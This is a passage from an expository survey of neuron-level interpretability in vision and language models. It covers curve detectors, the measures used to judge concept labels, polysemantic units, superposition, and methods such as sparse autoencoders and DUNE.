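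That leaves 45% for images in which he saw no suitable curve. Cammarata and colleagues think he missed many faint curves, partly because looking at hundreds of curves produces afterimages. The pictures of the contributions do show faint curves in many of these images, but such pictures may look curved whatever the photograph contains, because the unit's inputs come largely from units that detect lines and smaller curves.

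Drawn images avoid the difficulty, since whoever draws a curve knows its direction and radius. Simple drawings of curves raised the units' activity to as much as 24 standard deviations above their average on photographs. The units responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and colour and brightness had little effect. When the researchers turned a curve gradually, each unit's activity rose and fell smoothly around its preferred direction, and as one unit became inactive the next became active.

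They also drew angles, to check whether the units respond to any shape that points the right way. Angles produced a weaker response, mainly when one side lay along the preferred curve, and the response grew as they rounded off the corner. So the weak activity comes from shapes that partly fit a curve, and we don't need a second concept to explain it. The drawings also revealed a weakness, because barely visible changes in direction or curvature sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations.

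The coverage of directions also has gaps, and units that respond to curves in two directions partly fill them. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) re-examined these layers with sparse autoencoders and found that at least some units nobody had been able to interpret help represent something interpretable.

The evidence so far concerns only what excites the units. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) examined the weights and found that the units recognize curves by joining the short lines and edges detected by earlier units into an arc. They then set the weights of a new network by hand to do the same. Its units responded to drawn curves of various radii and orientations much as the original units do. This result would be hard to explain if "curve" were only a correlate of what the units compute.

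Later units combine the curve detectors' activity to detect circles, spirals and the boundaries of objects. This supports the claim that the network uses that activity as a sign of curves, since circles are made of curves. The weights alone don't show how much the final predictions depend on it. In the 2020 paper, "causality" means that curves cause the unit's activity, whereas Freiesleben's second condition concerns the effects of that activity. For the curve detectors, there is exceptionally good evidence that curves cause the activity and decent evidence that Freiesleben's second condition is met.

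The next layer also contains a unit that seems at first to detect upward-facing curves, with puzzling responses at two other angles. In photographs, it responds to the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle, so Cammarata and colleagues now prefer to describe it as a detector of tilted circles. They admit that choosing between a shape and an object involves some judgement at this depth. Few units may ever be studied this closely, since the curve family took them months rather than the week they expected.

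### Reading a unit by its output

In a transformer there is a quicker way to see what a unit does. A neuron in one of the small networks between attention steps has a fixed list of output weights, v. When its activation is a, it adds a·v to the running list of numbers that all later layers read:

new list = old list + a·v

Since v stays the same across inputs while the activation varies, a researcher can examine how adding v changes the model's output and treat that effect as the unit's concept.

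Suppose the last layer of a vision transformer computes the score for each category k by multiplying the running list by a list u_k, entry by entry, and adding up the results. The unit's direct contribution to that score is then a(u_k·v). If u_k·v is 0.3 for "bedroom", 0.2 for "hotel room" and −0.1 for "beach", a lamp that gives an activation of 5 adds 1.5 to "bedroom" and 1.0 to "hotel room", and subtracts 0.5 from "beach". The moon, with an activation of 1, has effects a fifth as large. This calculation leaves out what later layers do with the list, which may matter more than the direct contribution.

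Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, apply this view to units in language models. One unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes the name "John" both in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of what activates the unit doesn't mention "John". The unit looks incoherent when judged by its inputs, even though it contributes the same word in both cases.

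A unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the sampled cases. This is a share of cases, not of units, and it doesn't rule out a unit doing different things on different occasions. A unit may do so because activations in these models can also be negative, in which case the unit subtracts v. Separate evidence shows that the outputs have the effects one would expect from reading them. In *Part 2*, the companion piece (2026), Shone and Dunlap used units' output lists to steer what models wrote, and this worked about as well as methods that need training.

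Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, go further and treat a unit's function in the network as the main thing to describe, and the resemblance among the texts that activate it as secondary. They trace which earlier units drive a unit's activity and which later ones use it. They also found that setting the weakest 92.2% of these units' activations to zero for each input raised a large language model's loss by only 2.9%.

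These figures don't transfer directly to vision. A language model's output is a choice of word, so what a unit adds to it can be read as words, whereas an image classifier's output can be read only as its categories. The output of a perfect lamp unit would read as "bedroom, hotel room", and "lamp" could appear only if it were a category. A unit in the middle of a convolutional network feeds into the next layer's filters, where its effect depends on position and on what the other units are doing. Ablation by category and the GAN experiments are rougher ways to interpret a unit by its output, and they don't provide a rate to compare with the 1%.

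Looking at later layers has nevertheless changed at least one well-known interpretation of a vision model. In InceptionV1, a unit's response to cars appeared to spread into several units for dogs, and researchers thought the network was storing "car" this way so that later units could recover it. Cammarata, who helped find the example, now reports in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that no later unit uses that combination.

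### When the two readings disagree

A unit's use alone can't fix its concept. The network uses the X-ray unit that responds to one hospital's markings to raise the score for pneumonia, exactly as it would use a unit that responds to cloudy lungs. Their effect on the output doesn't distinguish the two units, but the doctor needs to know what excites the unit, because that is where the mistake lies. Freiesleben's requirement of both conditions handles this case correctly, since the unit fails the first condition for "lung opacity" and meets both for "hospital marking".

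Output readings also tend to be too coarse near the end of a classifier. The bed unit supports "bedroom" and "youth hostel", and so might a unit for lamps and another for curtains. If use alone determined a unit's concept, all three would have the concept "place to sleep", and we would lose information about how the network tells such places apart.

Interpreting a unit by its inputs can also err in the other direction, by splitting what belongs together. Cammarata describes a language-model unit that responds to the Titanic and also, apparently, to unrelated text. Much of that text had "boat" as its next word, which a tool that used only the preceding words could not detect. Here the output shows what the inputs have in common, but almost any mixture of inputs has some consequence in common. A unit that responds to lamps and pillows supports "bedroom" in both cases, but it would be a stretch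 to say that it detects one thing in the photographs. A shared output is more convincing if it predicts a new input that excites the unit, as the next word "boat" does.

The remaining case is a unit that clearly responds to something, such as lamps, but whose removal has no visible effect on the network's predictions. Before we decide that the network doesn't use the unit, we should remove it together with the other units that respond to lamps, because they may compensate for its loss. If accuracy on bedrooms drops only when the whole group is removed, the unit is redundant. If accuracy doesn't drop for bedrooms or any other class even then, the unit still responds to lamps, but the network doesn't use it to recognise anything.

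## How well a label must predict the unit's activity

Before we can say that a unit responds to lamps, we have to decide how closely its activity must follow them, whether or not the network uses the unit. A lenient standard requires only that nearly all the images that strongly activate the unit contain lamps. A strict one also requires the unit to respond to most lamps and to little else. The invented lamp unit meets the lenient standard, with a precision of 83%, but fails the strict one because it misses half of the lamps and responds weakly to 400 images without lamps.

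The choice of standard greatly affects how many units count as detectors. In 2014, Zhou and colleagues found many object detectors by looking at the 60 images that activated each unit most strongly. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020), Gale, Martin and colleagues applied stricter measures to similar networks and found none.

### Monarch butterflies in AlexNet

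They studied an AlexNet trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. They recorded the activations of 5,210 units in its last three hidden layers on the 721,536 training photographs that the network classified correctly. They then compared several measures of how strongly a unit prefers one category.

One is the class selectivity index that Morcos and colleagues used:

class selectivity = (μ_A − μ_other) / (μ_A + μ_other)

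where μ_A is the unit's average activation on category A and μ_other its average on everything else. Another is informedness, which is recall minus the false-positive rate (the share of images without the concept that switch the unit on), at whichever threshold makes the difference largest. The table also gives the values for the invented lamp unit, with activations of 5 on its strong images and 1 on its weak ones.

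| Measure | Meaning | Lamp unit | AlexNet units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of the top 60 | largest share of the 60 strongest images from one category | 0.83 | above 0.9 for 14 units in layer fc7 |
| Class selectivity | formula above | 0.96 | above 0.9 for 1,487 units in layer fc7 |
| Informedness | recall minus false-positive rate | 0.50 | 0.91 at best |
| Recall at perfect precision | share of the category that activates the unit more than any other image does | 0 | 0.08 at best |
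| Localist selectivity | whether the whole category activates the unit more than any other image does | no | no unit |

Many units have high class selectivity partly because most images don't activate them, which makes μ_other tiny. A unit that responded only to a single photograph of a lamp would score the maximum of 1. One AlexNet unit scores 0.81 for both "maypole" and "chainsaw", but the most common category among the images that activate it most strongly is "orangutan".

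Unit 1199 in layer fc6 illustrates the disagreement. Of the 60 images that activate it most, 59 show monarch butterflies, so its precision is 0.98. Its class selectivity is 0.92. But the collection contains 1,241 monarchs, so a threshold at the 60th image includes only 5% of them. Another 72 monarchs don't activate the unit at all. A lower threshold includes more monarchs, but other images soon outnumber them.

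Gale and colleagues report that at the threshold with the best informedness, more than 99% of the images that switch this unit on are not monarchs. They give the same figure for the unit with the highest informedness (0.91), which also prefers monarchs. For that second unit, the figure seems slightly too high. With an informedness of 0.91, at most 9% of the 720,000 non-monarch images can pass the threshold. That is about 65,000 images, so at most 98% of the images that switch the unit on can be something other than monarchs.

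The percentage of false alarms is high mainly because monarchs are rare, at one image in 581. In a collection that was half monarchs, the same unit with the same threshold would have a precision of at least 92%. The figure of "over 99% false alarms" therefore depends on the collection as well as the unit, and a reader who doesn't know how rare monarchs are will think the unit is worse than it is.

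The low recall is harder to explain away because it doesn't depend on how common monarchs are. Gale and colleagues conclude that networks of this kind "do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers".

They also checked units in two newer networks that Network Dissection labels "bus", using 100,000 ImageNet photographs, including 300 of buses. The most precise unit had 58 buses among its 100 strongest images, and several had none, although all had passed the IoU cut-off of 0.04. The units did respond to buses. In one, the average activation was 158 on buses and 15 on other images. Some apparent errors may be correct responses, because ImageNet gives each photograph only one label, so a response to a bus in a photograph labelled "traffic light" would count as a false alarm.

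### Whether the unit detects a part or a texture

These units may detect something smaller than an object. Unit 1199, for example, might respond to orange wings with black veins. In that case, it would not be an error for the unit to stay inactive when a monarch's wings are folded, or to respond to another butterfly with the same pattern. Gale and colleagues partly agree, since they think the unit responds to unknown features that are more common in monarchs than elsewhere. Their measures test only whole categories, so they can't rule out that the unit is a good detector of a wing pattern.

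But the reply is informative only once someone names the feature, because every unit is a perfect detector of "whatever activates this unit". If the feature is the wing pattern, most of the 72 monarch images that leave the unit inactive should show no open wings, and most of the other images that activate it strongly should contain a similar pattern. Replacing "monarch" with "orange wings with black veins" should then raise both precision and recall. If only one of them rises, the new label may just be narrower or broader than the old one.

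The reply partly succeeds for the curve detectors in InceptionV1, because "curve" names a shape rather than an object category. But most photographs with suitable curves activated the unit weakly or not at all. A label can therefore correctly identify what causes a unit's activity and still have low recall at a high threshold.

### Two labels with the same accuracy

To judge any label, for a part or a whole object, we need to know how often the unit's activity and the concept occur together and apart. Yan and colleagues give two made-up cases in which the unit is on for 5% of images. The first four rows of the table give the share of images in each situation, and the remaining rows are calculated from them.

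| | Common concept | Rare concept |
|---|---|---|
| Unit off, concept absent | 0.93 | 0.9499 |
| Unit off, concept present | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| Unit on, concept absent | 0.02 | 0.0491 |
| Unit on, concept present | 0.03 | 0.0009 |
| Accuracy | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.018 |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| IoU | 0.43 | 0.018 |
| Informedness | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Correlation | 0.58 | 0.12 |

Accuracy is the sum of the first and fourth rows. Nearly all of it comes from images where the unit is off and the concept is absent, so it hardly distinguishes the two labels. Precision is 0.03/0.05 in the first case and 0.0009/0.05 in the second. Recall is 0.03/0.05 in the first and 0.0009/0.001 in the second, and IoU is 0.03/0.07 in the first and 0.0009/0.0501 in the second.

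In 10,000 images, the second unit would be on for 500, of which 9 contain the concept, and it would miss only one image that does. Suppose the concept is "monarch butterfly" and the unit responds to anything orange. Testing the label only on pictures of monarchs would make it look accurate, because 90% of them switch the unit on, even though almost none of the images that switch the unit on contain a monarch.

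Informedness is higher for the second label than for the first, because 491 false alarms are only 5% of the images without the concept. For the same reason, the best AlexNet unit can have an informedness of 0.91 even though almost none of the images above its threshold show a monarch. IoU and correlation are both higher for the first label, which seems right if the label is supposed to describe the unit.

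### Which measures notice a bad label

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues propose two sanity checks for such measures. Both checks involve damaging a label that fits a unit well.

- In the missing labels test, they randomly remove half of the marks saying that an image contains the concept. This imitates a label that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats.
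- In the extra labels test, they add marks to random images until about twice as many are marked. This imitates a label that is too broad, such as "animal" for a unit that responds only to dogs.

The score should fall in both tests. A measure passes if its score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units in every version of the tests. The tests used real units in vision and language models, as well as simulated units that match a concept perfectly.

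When a concept is rare, many measures barely change even if many of its labels are wrong. Suppose a unit matches a concept perfectly and both occur in 10 of 10,000 images. If we also mark 10 wrong images, accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.999, and precision stays at 1 because every image that activates the unit is still marked. IoU drops to 0.5. If we instead remove 5 correct marks from the original labels, accuracy falls only to 0.9995, and recall stays at 1 because every marked image still activates the unit. IoU is again 0.5.

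The first two columns of results below give the share of real units for which the score fell. The last column comes from a separate test on units with a known concept, such as output units. In that test, Oikarinen and colleagues scored every pairing of a unit with a label and checked whether the correct pairings ranked above the incorrect ones. A value of 1 is perfect, and random scores would give about 0. The table uses "precision" and "recall" in their usual senses.

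| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels | Ranking of known labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.72 |
| Informedness, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 64.2% | 99.5% | 0.81 |
| AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | 0.76 |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | 0.70 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |

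AUC is the chance that an image with the concept activates the unit more than an image without it. The mean activation difference compares the unit's average activation on the two kinds of image. Of the 18 measures tested, five passed: IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall) and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). Correlation did best on the units with known concepts, probably because it uses the whole range of activations and needs no threshold.

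Even a good measure can fail if the test images are poorly chosen. When half the test images came from a unit's strongest examples and half were random, correlation detected the extra labels for only 60% of units.

Passing both tests is a minimum requirement, as Oikarinen and colleagues say. The tests help us choose a measure, but they don't help us decide what score a unit needs to count as a detector, because IoU is an equally sound measure whether the unit scores 0.05 or 0.90.

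Some researchers still confirm labels with recall alone. The 80% rule in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* depends only on how many web pictures of the concept activate the unit. By this rule, 32 of the 64 units studied, all in one layer of the network, have a confirmed label. The study also reports a second figure for each unit, which seems to be the share of other pictures that activate it, though the definition is unclear. This figure ranges from 23% for "crosswalk" to 78% for "fence". If one picture in 32 showed a fence, only about 4% of the pictures that activated the fence unit would contain one.

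In a statistical test in the same study, 29 of the 32 units, including the fence unit, responded more strongly to their own pictures than to others. The fence unit's difference in average response is therefore real, but that is a much weaker claim than "this unit detects fences".

### What a finite dataset can guarantee

A label's measured score also depends on which images happened to be in the probing dataset. Yan and colleagues treat labelling a unit as machine learning in reverse, because it means finding a concept that matches part of a network rather than a network that matches human labels. The mathematics that bounds a trained model's error on new data can therefore also bound the error of a label's score.

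Let C be the set of candidate concepts, |C| their number, and δ the accepted risk of being wrong. Their first result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate satisfies

|measured sim(f, c) − true sim(f, c)| ≤ r

where the "true" score is the one we would get from unlimited images of the same kind. For the measures below, r is the margin we met earlier for precision, but with the risk δ divided among the candidates:

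r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / (2n) )

Here n is the number of images that count toward the measure: all images for accuracy, those that activate the unit for precision, those that contain the concept for recall, and those that do either or both for IoU.

With 10,000 images, 1,000 candidates and a 5% risk, the margins for the two cases above are as follows.

| Measure | Common concept: images that count | Margin | Rare concept: images that count | Margin |
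|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10,000 | 2 points | 10,000 | 2 points |
| Precision | 500 | 10 points | 500 | 10 points |
| Recall | 500 | 10 points | 10 | 73 points |
| IoU | 700 | 9 points | 501 | 10 points |

The 90% recall for the rare concept means little because it is based on only 10 images. Accuracy has the smallest margin of error, but it is nearly the same for both labels.

A second result concerns the label that wins the search, ĉ. If c* is the candidate with the highest true score, then

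sim(f, ĉ) ≥ sim(f, c*) − 2r

The margin r is doubled because the winning label's measured score may be too high by r while the best label's is too low by r. Here, the winner's true IoU could be about 21 points below the best label's. If the best label has an IoU of only 0.20, the winner's could therefore be zero. Reducing the gap to 2 points would take about a hundred times as many images. These are worst-case limits, and in simulations the errors shrank at the predicted rate as the dataset grew.

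Yan and colleagues' bootstrap sets of labels are more practical. To build one, they label the unit 100 times, each time using a resample of the dataset that is as large as the original but repeats some images. They then add labels to the set, most frequent first, until it accounts for 95 of the 100 runs.

If "dog" wins 70 times, "fur" 26 times and "animal" 4 times, the set contains "dog" and "fur". The table shows how stable the labels were for three networks.

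| Network | Runs won by the top label: Network Dissection | CLIP-Dissect | Labels needed to cover 90% of runs: Network Dissection | CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79% | 67% | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 91% | 51% | 1.3 | 5.9 |
| ConvNeXt (newer convolutional network) | 28% | 54% | 7.0 | 5.6 |

Network Dissection is the more stable method in the first two networks but not in the third, so several other labels sometimes do nearly as well as the one assigned. Repeating the runs adds only modest work, because the network needs to process each image only once. For one network, 100 runs of CLIP-Dissect took about 30% longer than a single run.

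Yan and colleagues prove a lower limit on the chance that such a set contains the best label. They assume that the best label is among the candidates and leads every other candidate by some fixed amount. The first assumption fails for the whisker unit, which could receive "cat" in all 100 runs because "whisker" isn't on the list. A bigger lead or more images makes the set more reliable. Yan and colleagues also treat the 100 runs as independent, although all of them reuse the same original images. If those images are unrepresentative, every run may produce the same wrong label.

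### Asking people about all images

In the usual human test, raters see the images that activate a unit most strongly and judge whether the label fits them, which measures only precision. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, wanted to estimate the correlation between the label and the unit's activity over all images instead. Asking three raters about each of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set would cost about $600 for one label.

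A small random sample doesn't solve the problem. If 1% of images contain lamps, 90 random images have a 40% chance of containing none. They therefore use importance sampling, which picks informative images more often and then corrects for having done so. The chance of picking image x is roughly

q(x) ∝ |ā(x) · c̄(x)|

Here ā(x) is how far the unit's activation is from its average, and c̄(x) is the same for SigLIP's estimate of whether the concept is present. A small added constant gives every image some chance of being picked. If the method picks an image 20 times as often as random sampling would, that image gets a twentieth of the weight. The expected result stays the same, but reaching a given accuracy takes about a thirtieth as many images.

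Raters also gave wrong answers about 13% of the time in a trial. Suppose two raters say that an image contains a lamp, and lamps appear in 1% of images. A vote would count the image as containing a lamp, but by Bayes' rule the odds are (0.01/0.99) × (0.87/0.13)², or about 0.45, so the probability is only 31%. If SigLIP's estimate before the ratings had been 50% instead of 1%, the probability would be 98%. Combining the ratings with SigLIP's estimates in this way cut the number of ratings needed by another factor of five.

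The study compared five labelling methods on 100 units each from ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, using 90 images and two raters per label. It cost $720, compared with an estimated $108,000 without the two improvements. Linear explanations limited to a single concept gave the best labels, with average correlations of 0.21 and 0.24. CLIP-Dissect's labels averaged 0.18 and 0.19, and those from MAIA, the agent that can run its own experiments, averaged 0.13 and 0.15. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that methods based on the images that activate a unit most strongly produce labels that are too specific.

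These results weaken the reply that units detect parts or textures. Two of the methods could produce any phrase, including the name of a part, and still did no better. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in a unit's activity. But there may be better phrases that no method produced, and rating errors lower the correlations somewhat. The study also tested only late layers.

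### Testing labels on generated images

*CoSy*, the benchmark on which LINE did well, avoids human raters by testing labels on generated pictures. Besides the AUC, which here compares generated pictures with ordinary photographs, it reports

MAD = (average on generated pictures − average on photographs) / standard deviation on photographs

Kopf and others checked their method by testing output units with their correct category names. These names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99 in four networks, while random names scored between 0.44 and 0.49, close to guessing. The networks responded slightly more strongly to generated pictures than to real ones of the same category.

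For hidden units near the end of ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect's labels had an AUC of 0.95, and MILAN's had an AUC of 0.44. Part of MILAN's poor result comes from phrases such as "white areas" and "similar patterns", which an image generator can't easily draw. Labels for units in earlier layers scored lower.

A unit can have a high AUC for a concept and still respond to many other things. In the rare-concept case from Yan and colleagues, an image with the concept would activate the unit more strongly than one without it about 93% of the time, counting ties as half. Yet only 1.8% of the images that activate the unit contain the concept. Neither of CoSy's scores passes the missing labels test, so both tend to favour labels that are too narrow. Bouanani and colleagues note that simply averaging a unit's activation on generated pictures has a further weakness, because the unit may respond just as strongly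 to pictures of many other things.

Despite their average AUC of 0.95, the labels that Zaigrajew and colleagues produced with LINE have an average correlation of only about 0.05 with the units' activity on real photographs. This figure may be too low. CLIP-Dissect's labels for the same layer of ResNet-50 average 0.03 in this study but 0.19 in an automated test by Oikarinen and colleagues. The size of the correlation evidently depends on details such as the word list and how SigLIP's scores are used, so the ranking of the methods is more informative than the exact values.

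### What would settle the dispute

Part of the disagreement is about what "detector" means, which no experiment can settle, as Gale and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest a reasonable middle position, that some threshold should give more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. Precision and recall would then both exceed 50%, which implies an IoU above one third. In the first case, the label for the common concept meets this standard, but the label for the rare concept doesn't. The invented lamp unit narrowly fails because its recall is exactly 50%.

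This standard is sensible if "detects lamps" is meant to let a reader predict the unit's activity. It is too strict as a test of whether the unit is useful to the network. Later layers can combine weak evidence from several units, so a network could recognise butterflies well even if no single unit met the standard for a butterfly detector. The best AlexNet unit for monarchs is at least 11 times as likely to be on for a monarch as for another image. If three such units were on and their errors were independent, the chance that the image showed a monarch would rise from 1 in 581 to about 70%.

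The factual part of the dispute is whether a better label would remove most of a unit's apparent errors. For unit 1199, someone could write down a candidate label, such as "orange wings with black veins", then test it on photographs that weren't used to choose it. The photographs should include monarchs with closed wings, other butterflies with the same pattern, and orange objects without veins. Raters who can't see the activations should mark where the pattern is present. If precision and recall are both well above the values for "monarch", the unit detects a part and Gale and colleagues tested the wrong concept. If no short label achieves this after a serious search, "detector" is the wrong description of the unit, even if its 60 strongest images look convincing.

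Researchers could also make the lenient and strict standards easier to compare by reporting precision and recall at a stated threshold, along with how common the concept is in the test images. A label can be good enough for one use and not for another. A doctor who sees that the "lung opacity" unit is active needs high precision among patients like theirs, while someone who relies on the unit to flag every case of lung opacity needs high recall.

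## Whether one unit has one concept

When a unit such as AlexNet's unit 1199 misses most of the monarchs, the network might be representing monarchs through several units together, none of which follows monarchs closely by itself. If so, a better label wouldn't help, because a single unit would be the wrong thing to label.

The main alternative is a direction, which is a fixed weighting of a layer's units. If h is the list of the layer's activations at one position in an image and v is the list of weights, the direction's value is the weighted sum v·h. A unit is a direction with one weight of 1 and all the others 0. A layer of 256 units has 256 of these directions and infinitely many others, and it isn't obvious why the 256 should match concepts better than the rest.

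### Random mixtures of units

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy and colleagues (2013) compared the images that most strongly activate a single unit with the images that score highest on a random direction in the same layer. The two sets looked equally coherent, so they found no sign that single units match concepts better than random directions do. If this is right, "this unit detects lamps" may be true, but a random mixture of units could have received a similar label.

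Bau and colleagues treated this as the default assumption and tested it with Network Dissection's scores instead of people's impressions. They took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, and rotated the layer. A rotation replaces every unit with a mixture of all 256, chosen so that no information is lost:

r = Qh, with QᵀQ = I

Here Q is a 256 by 256 table of weights drawn at random from all possible rotations, and I is the table that leaves a list unchanged. Turning the layer all the way to Q caused the 80% drop in matched concepts mentioned earlier. They also turned the layer only part of the way towards Q, and the number of matched concepts fell further the more they turned it.

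The rotation does not affect accuracy, because the next layer can undo it. If the rest of the network computes g(h), we can replace it with g′(r) = g(Qᵀr), which gives the same output for every image. For example, suppose a layer has two units, one that responds to lamps and one that responds to beds, and a unit in the next layer gives them weights of 1 and 2. If we rotate the layer by 45 degrees and rotate the weights in the same way, to −0.71 and 2.12, the weighted sum stays the same.

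| Image | Original units | Rotated units | Next unit's sum, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 5 and 0 | 3.54 and 3.54 | 5 |
| Bed | 0 and 4 | −2.83 and 2.83 | 8 |

The sums are unchanged, but the second rotated unit now responds to both lamps and beds. A network can therefore be exactly as accurate with units that are much harder to label.

ReLU is a likely reason that training favours the units' own directions, because it acts on each unit separately. If we rotated the layer before ReLU, ReLU would change the bed's −2.83 to 0, and undoing the rotation would give 2 and 2 instead of 0 and 4. The values reaching the next layer would no longer indicate that the photograph showed a bed and no lamp.

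The two findings can be reconciled because they come from different tests. Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the highest-scoring images. In a late layer, photographs of the same kind of thing produce similar activations, so a direction that happens to give one bedroom a high score usually does the same for several others. Almost any direction will then have coherent top examples. Bau and colleagues compared regions across a whole dataset, a test that is harder to pass by luck.

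Their experiment shows that units match concepts better than random directions do, at least in this layer. It leaves open whether some carefully chosen mixtures match even better. It also can't show that a unit has only one concept, because it counts only the best label for each unit, even when several pass.

### Concepts that need several units

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) learned a weight for every filter in a layer, separately for each concept, so that the weighted sum of the filters' activation maps outlined the concept as closely as possible. Most concepts needed several filters, and many filters helped with more than one concept.

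Part of this is unsurprising because a single filter is one of the mixtures the method can choose, so the best mixture can't do worse than the best filter on the images used for learning.

*Net2Vec* is good evidence against the idea that each concept has its own unit, but a unit that helps to detect several concepts may still respond to only one thing. In 2014, Zhou and colleagues found six units that each detected a different type of lamp. Detecting lamps in general would take all six, although each unit has one concept. A unit that detects black and white stripes could similarly help to outline both zebras and crosswalks without detecting two things.

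### The unit for cats and cars

Polysemantic units are a more direct challenge. The best-known example, from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), is unit 55 of layer 4e in InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The usual reading, given in AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons*, is that cats and cars share nothing that explains the response, as far as anyone can tell.

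*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains why such units make a network harder to understand. If each unit had a simple concept, we might hope to understand the network by tracing which concepts feed into which. But if a later unit has a large positive weight from the cat-and-car unit, we can't tell from that weight whether the later unit detects whiskers or headlights. We would have to work it out from the later unit's other inputs.

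### Superposition

The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents concepts as overlapping directions when it must represent more concepts than it has units. The overlap does little harm as long as the overlapping concepts rarely appear together.

Two units are enough to store three concepts in this way. For example, a dog might produce the activations (1, 0), a car (0, 1) and a lamp (0.71, 0.71). Each of three units in the next layer uses a different one of these pairs as its weights, adds a constant of −0.8 and applies ReLU.

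| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | "Dog" reader | "Car" reader | "Lamp" reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Lamp | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Dog and car | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Unit 1 responds to both dogs and lamps, but the readers still identify each concept correctly when it appears alone. They can fail when concepts appear together, as in the last row, where a photograph of a dog beside a car activates the lamp reader more strongly than a lamp does.

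Larger layers have far more room for nearly perpendicular directions. A layer of 256 units can have only 256 directions that are all perpendicular to each other, but two random directions there typically have a cosine of only about 0.06, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. The network could therefore represent many more than 256 concepts in that layer with only slight interference.

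Superposition is one of several explanations for polysemantic units. The rotated layer above had two units and two concepts with perpendicular directions, but one of its units still responded to both lamps and beds. Finding a polysemantic unit therefore doesn't establish that the network represents more concepts than it has units.

### Replacing the units or splitting them

If the network does store concepts in overlapping directions, we need a way to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder learns a list of directions d₁, d₂, … that can describe each activation list h in a few terms. It minimises

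|h − Σ zᵢdᵢ|² + λ Σ zᵢ

where zᵢ, which can't be negative, is how much of direction i it uses, and λ sets the price of using more. In the example, a lamp gives h = (0.71, 0.71). The autoencoder could describe this as 0.71 of "dog" plus 0.71 of "car", for a total of 1.42, or as 1 of "lamp". The second is cheaper, and it is right.

For the dog beside the car, though, h = (1, 1). The coefficients in the correct description add up to 2, while 1.41 of "lamp" fits just as well with a smaller total, so the description with the smallest total is wrong about the photograph. Sparse autoencoders can also find readable directions in language models with random weights, so a readable list doesn't prove that the network uses those directions. In practice, they don't reproduce the activations exactly, and replacing the original activations with their reconstructions can lower the network's performance.

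*DUNE* (2026) avoids that error by splitting each unit instead of replacing the layer.

1. Find the positions or patches that excite the unit most, in a probing dataset with no labels.
2. For each one, multiply every input from the previous layer by its weight, to see which inputs drove the response.
3. Group the responses that had similar inputs. The method of grouping also decides how many groups there are.
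4. Create one subunit for each group. An input that clearly matters more to one group goes to that subunit, and the subunits share the rest equally.

Suppose a unit has inputs for fur, waves and brightness, with weights of 2, 3 and 1. A dog photograph has inputs of 2, 0 and 1, so fur contributes 4 and brightness 1, for a total of 5. An ocean photograph has inputs of 0, 1 and 1, so waves contribute 3 and brightness 1, for a total of 4. *DUNE* would assign fur to one subunit and waves to the other, and could split brightness between them.

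| Photograph | Original unit | "Dog" subunit (2, 0, 0.5) | "Ocean" subunit (0, 3, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Ocean | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

The subunits add up to the original sum, so the network's predictions don't change. One real unit in the last layer of DINOv2 responded most strongly to images of dogs, violins and oceans, and the images for its subunits were much more coherent. Across several models, the subunits were about as coherent as those from the best other methods, or more so.

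It is useful that the subunits add up exactly to the original unit, but this isn't evidence that the split is right, because any division of the weights would do the same. The evidence has to come from the coherence of the subunits. In the original network, later layers receive only the total. If a unit responds to both dogs and oceans, later units can't treat the two responses differently unless they use other units to tell them apart. *DUNE* therefore shows that a unit's response has several kinds of cause, but the network may still use the unit in one way.

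### A new reading of the old examples

In October 2026, Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the earlier paper's main examples were misread. He calls his essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), describes the new reading of the cat-and-car unit as a detector of V shapes. Pointed fox faces, flames, the tapering fronts of cars and the V of water from a fireboat activate it. Round faces, balls and wheels push its sum below zero, so the unit stays off.

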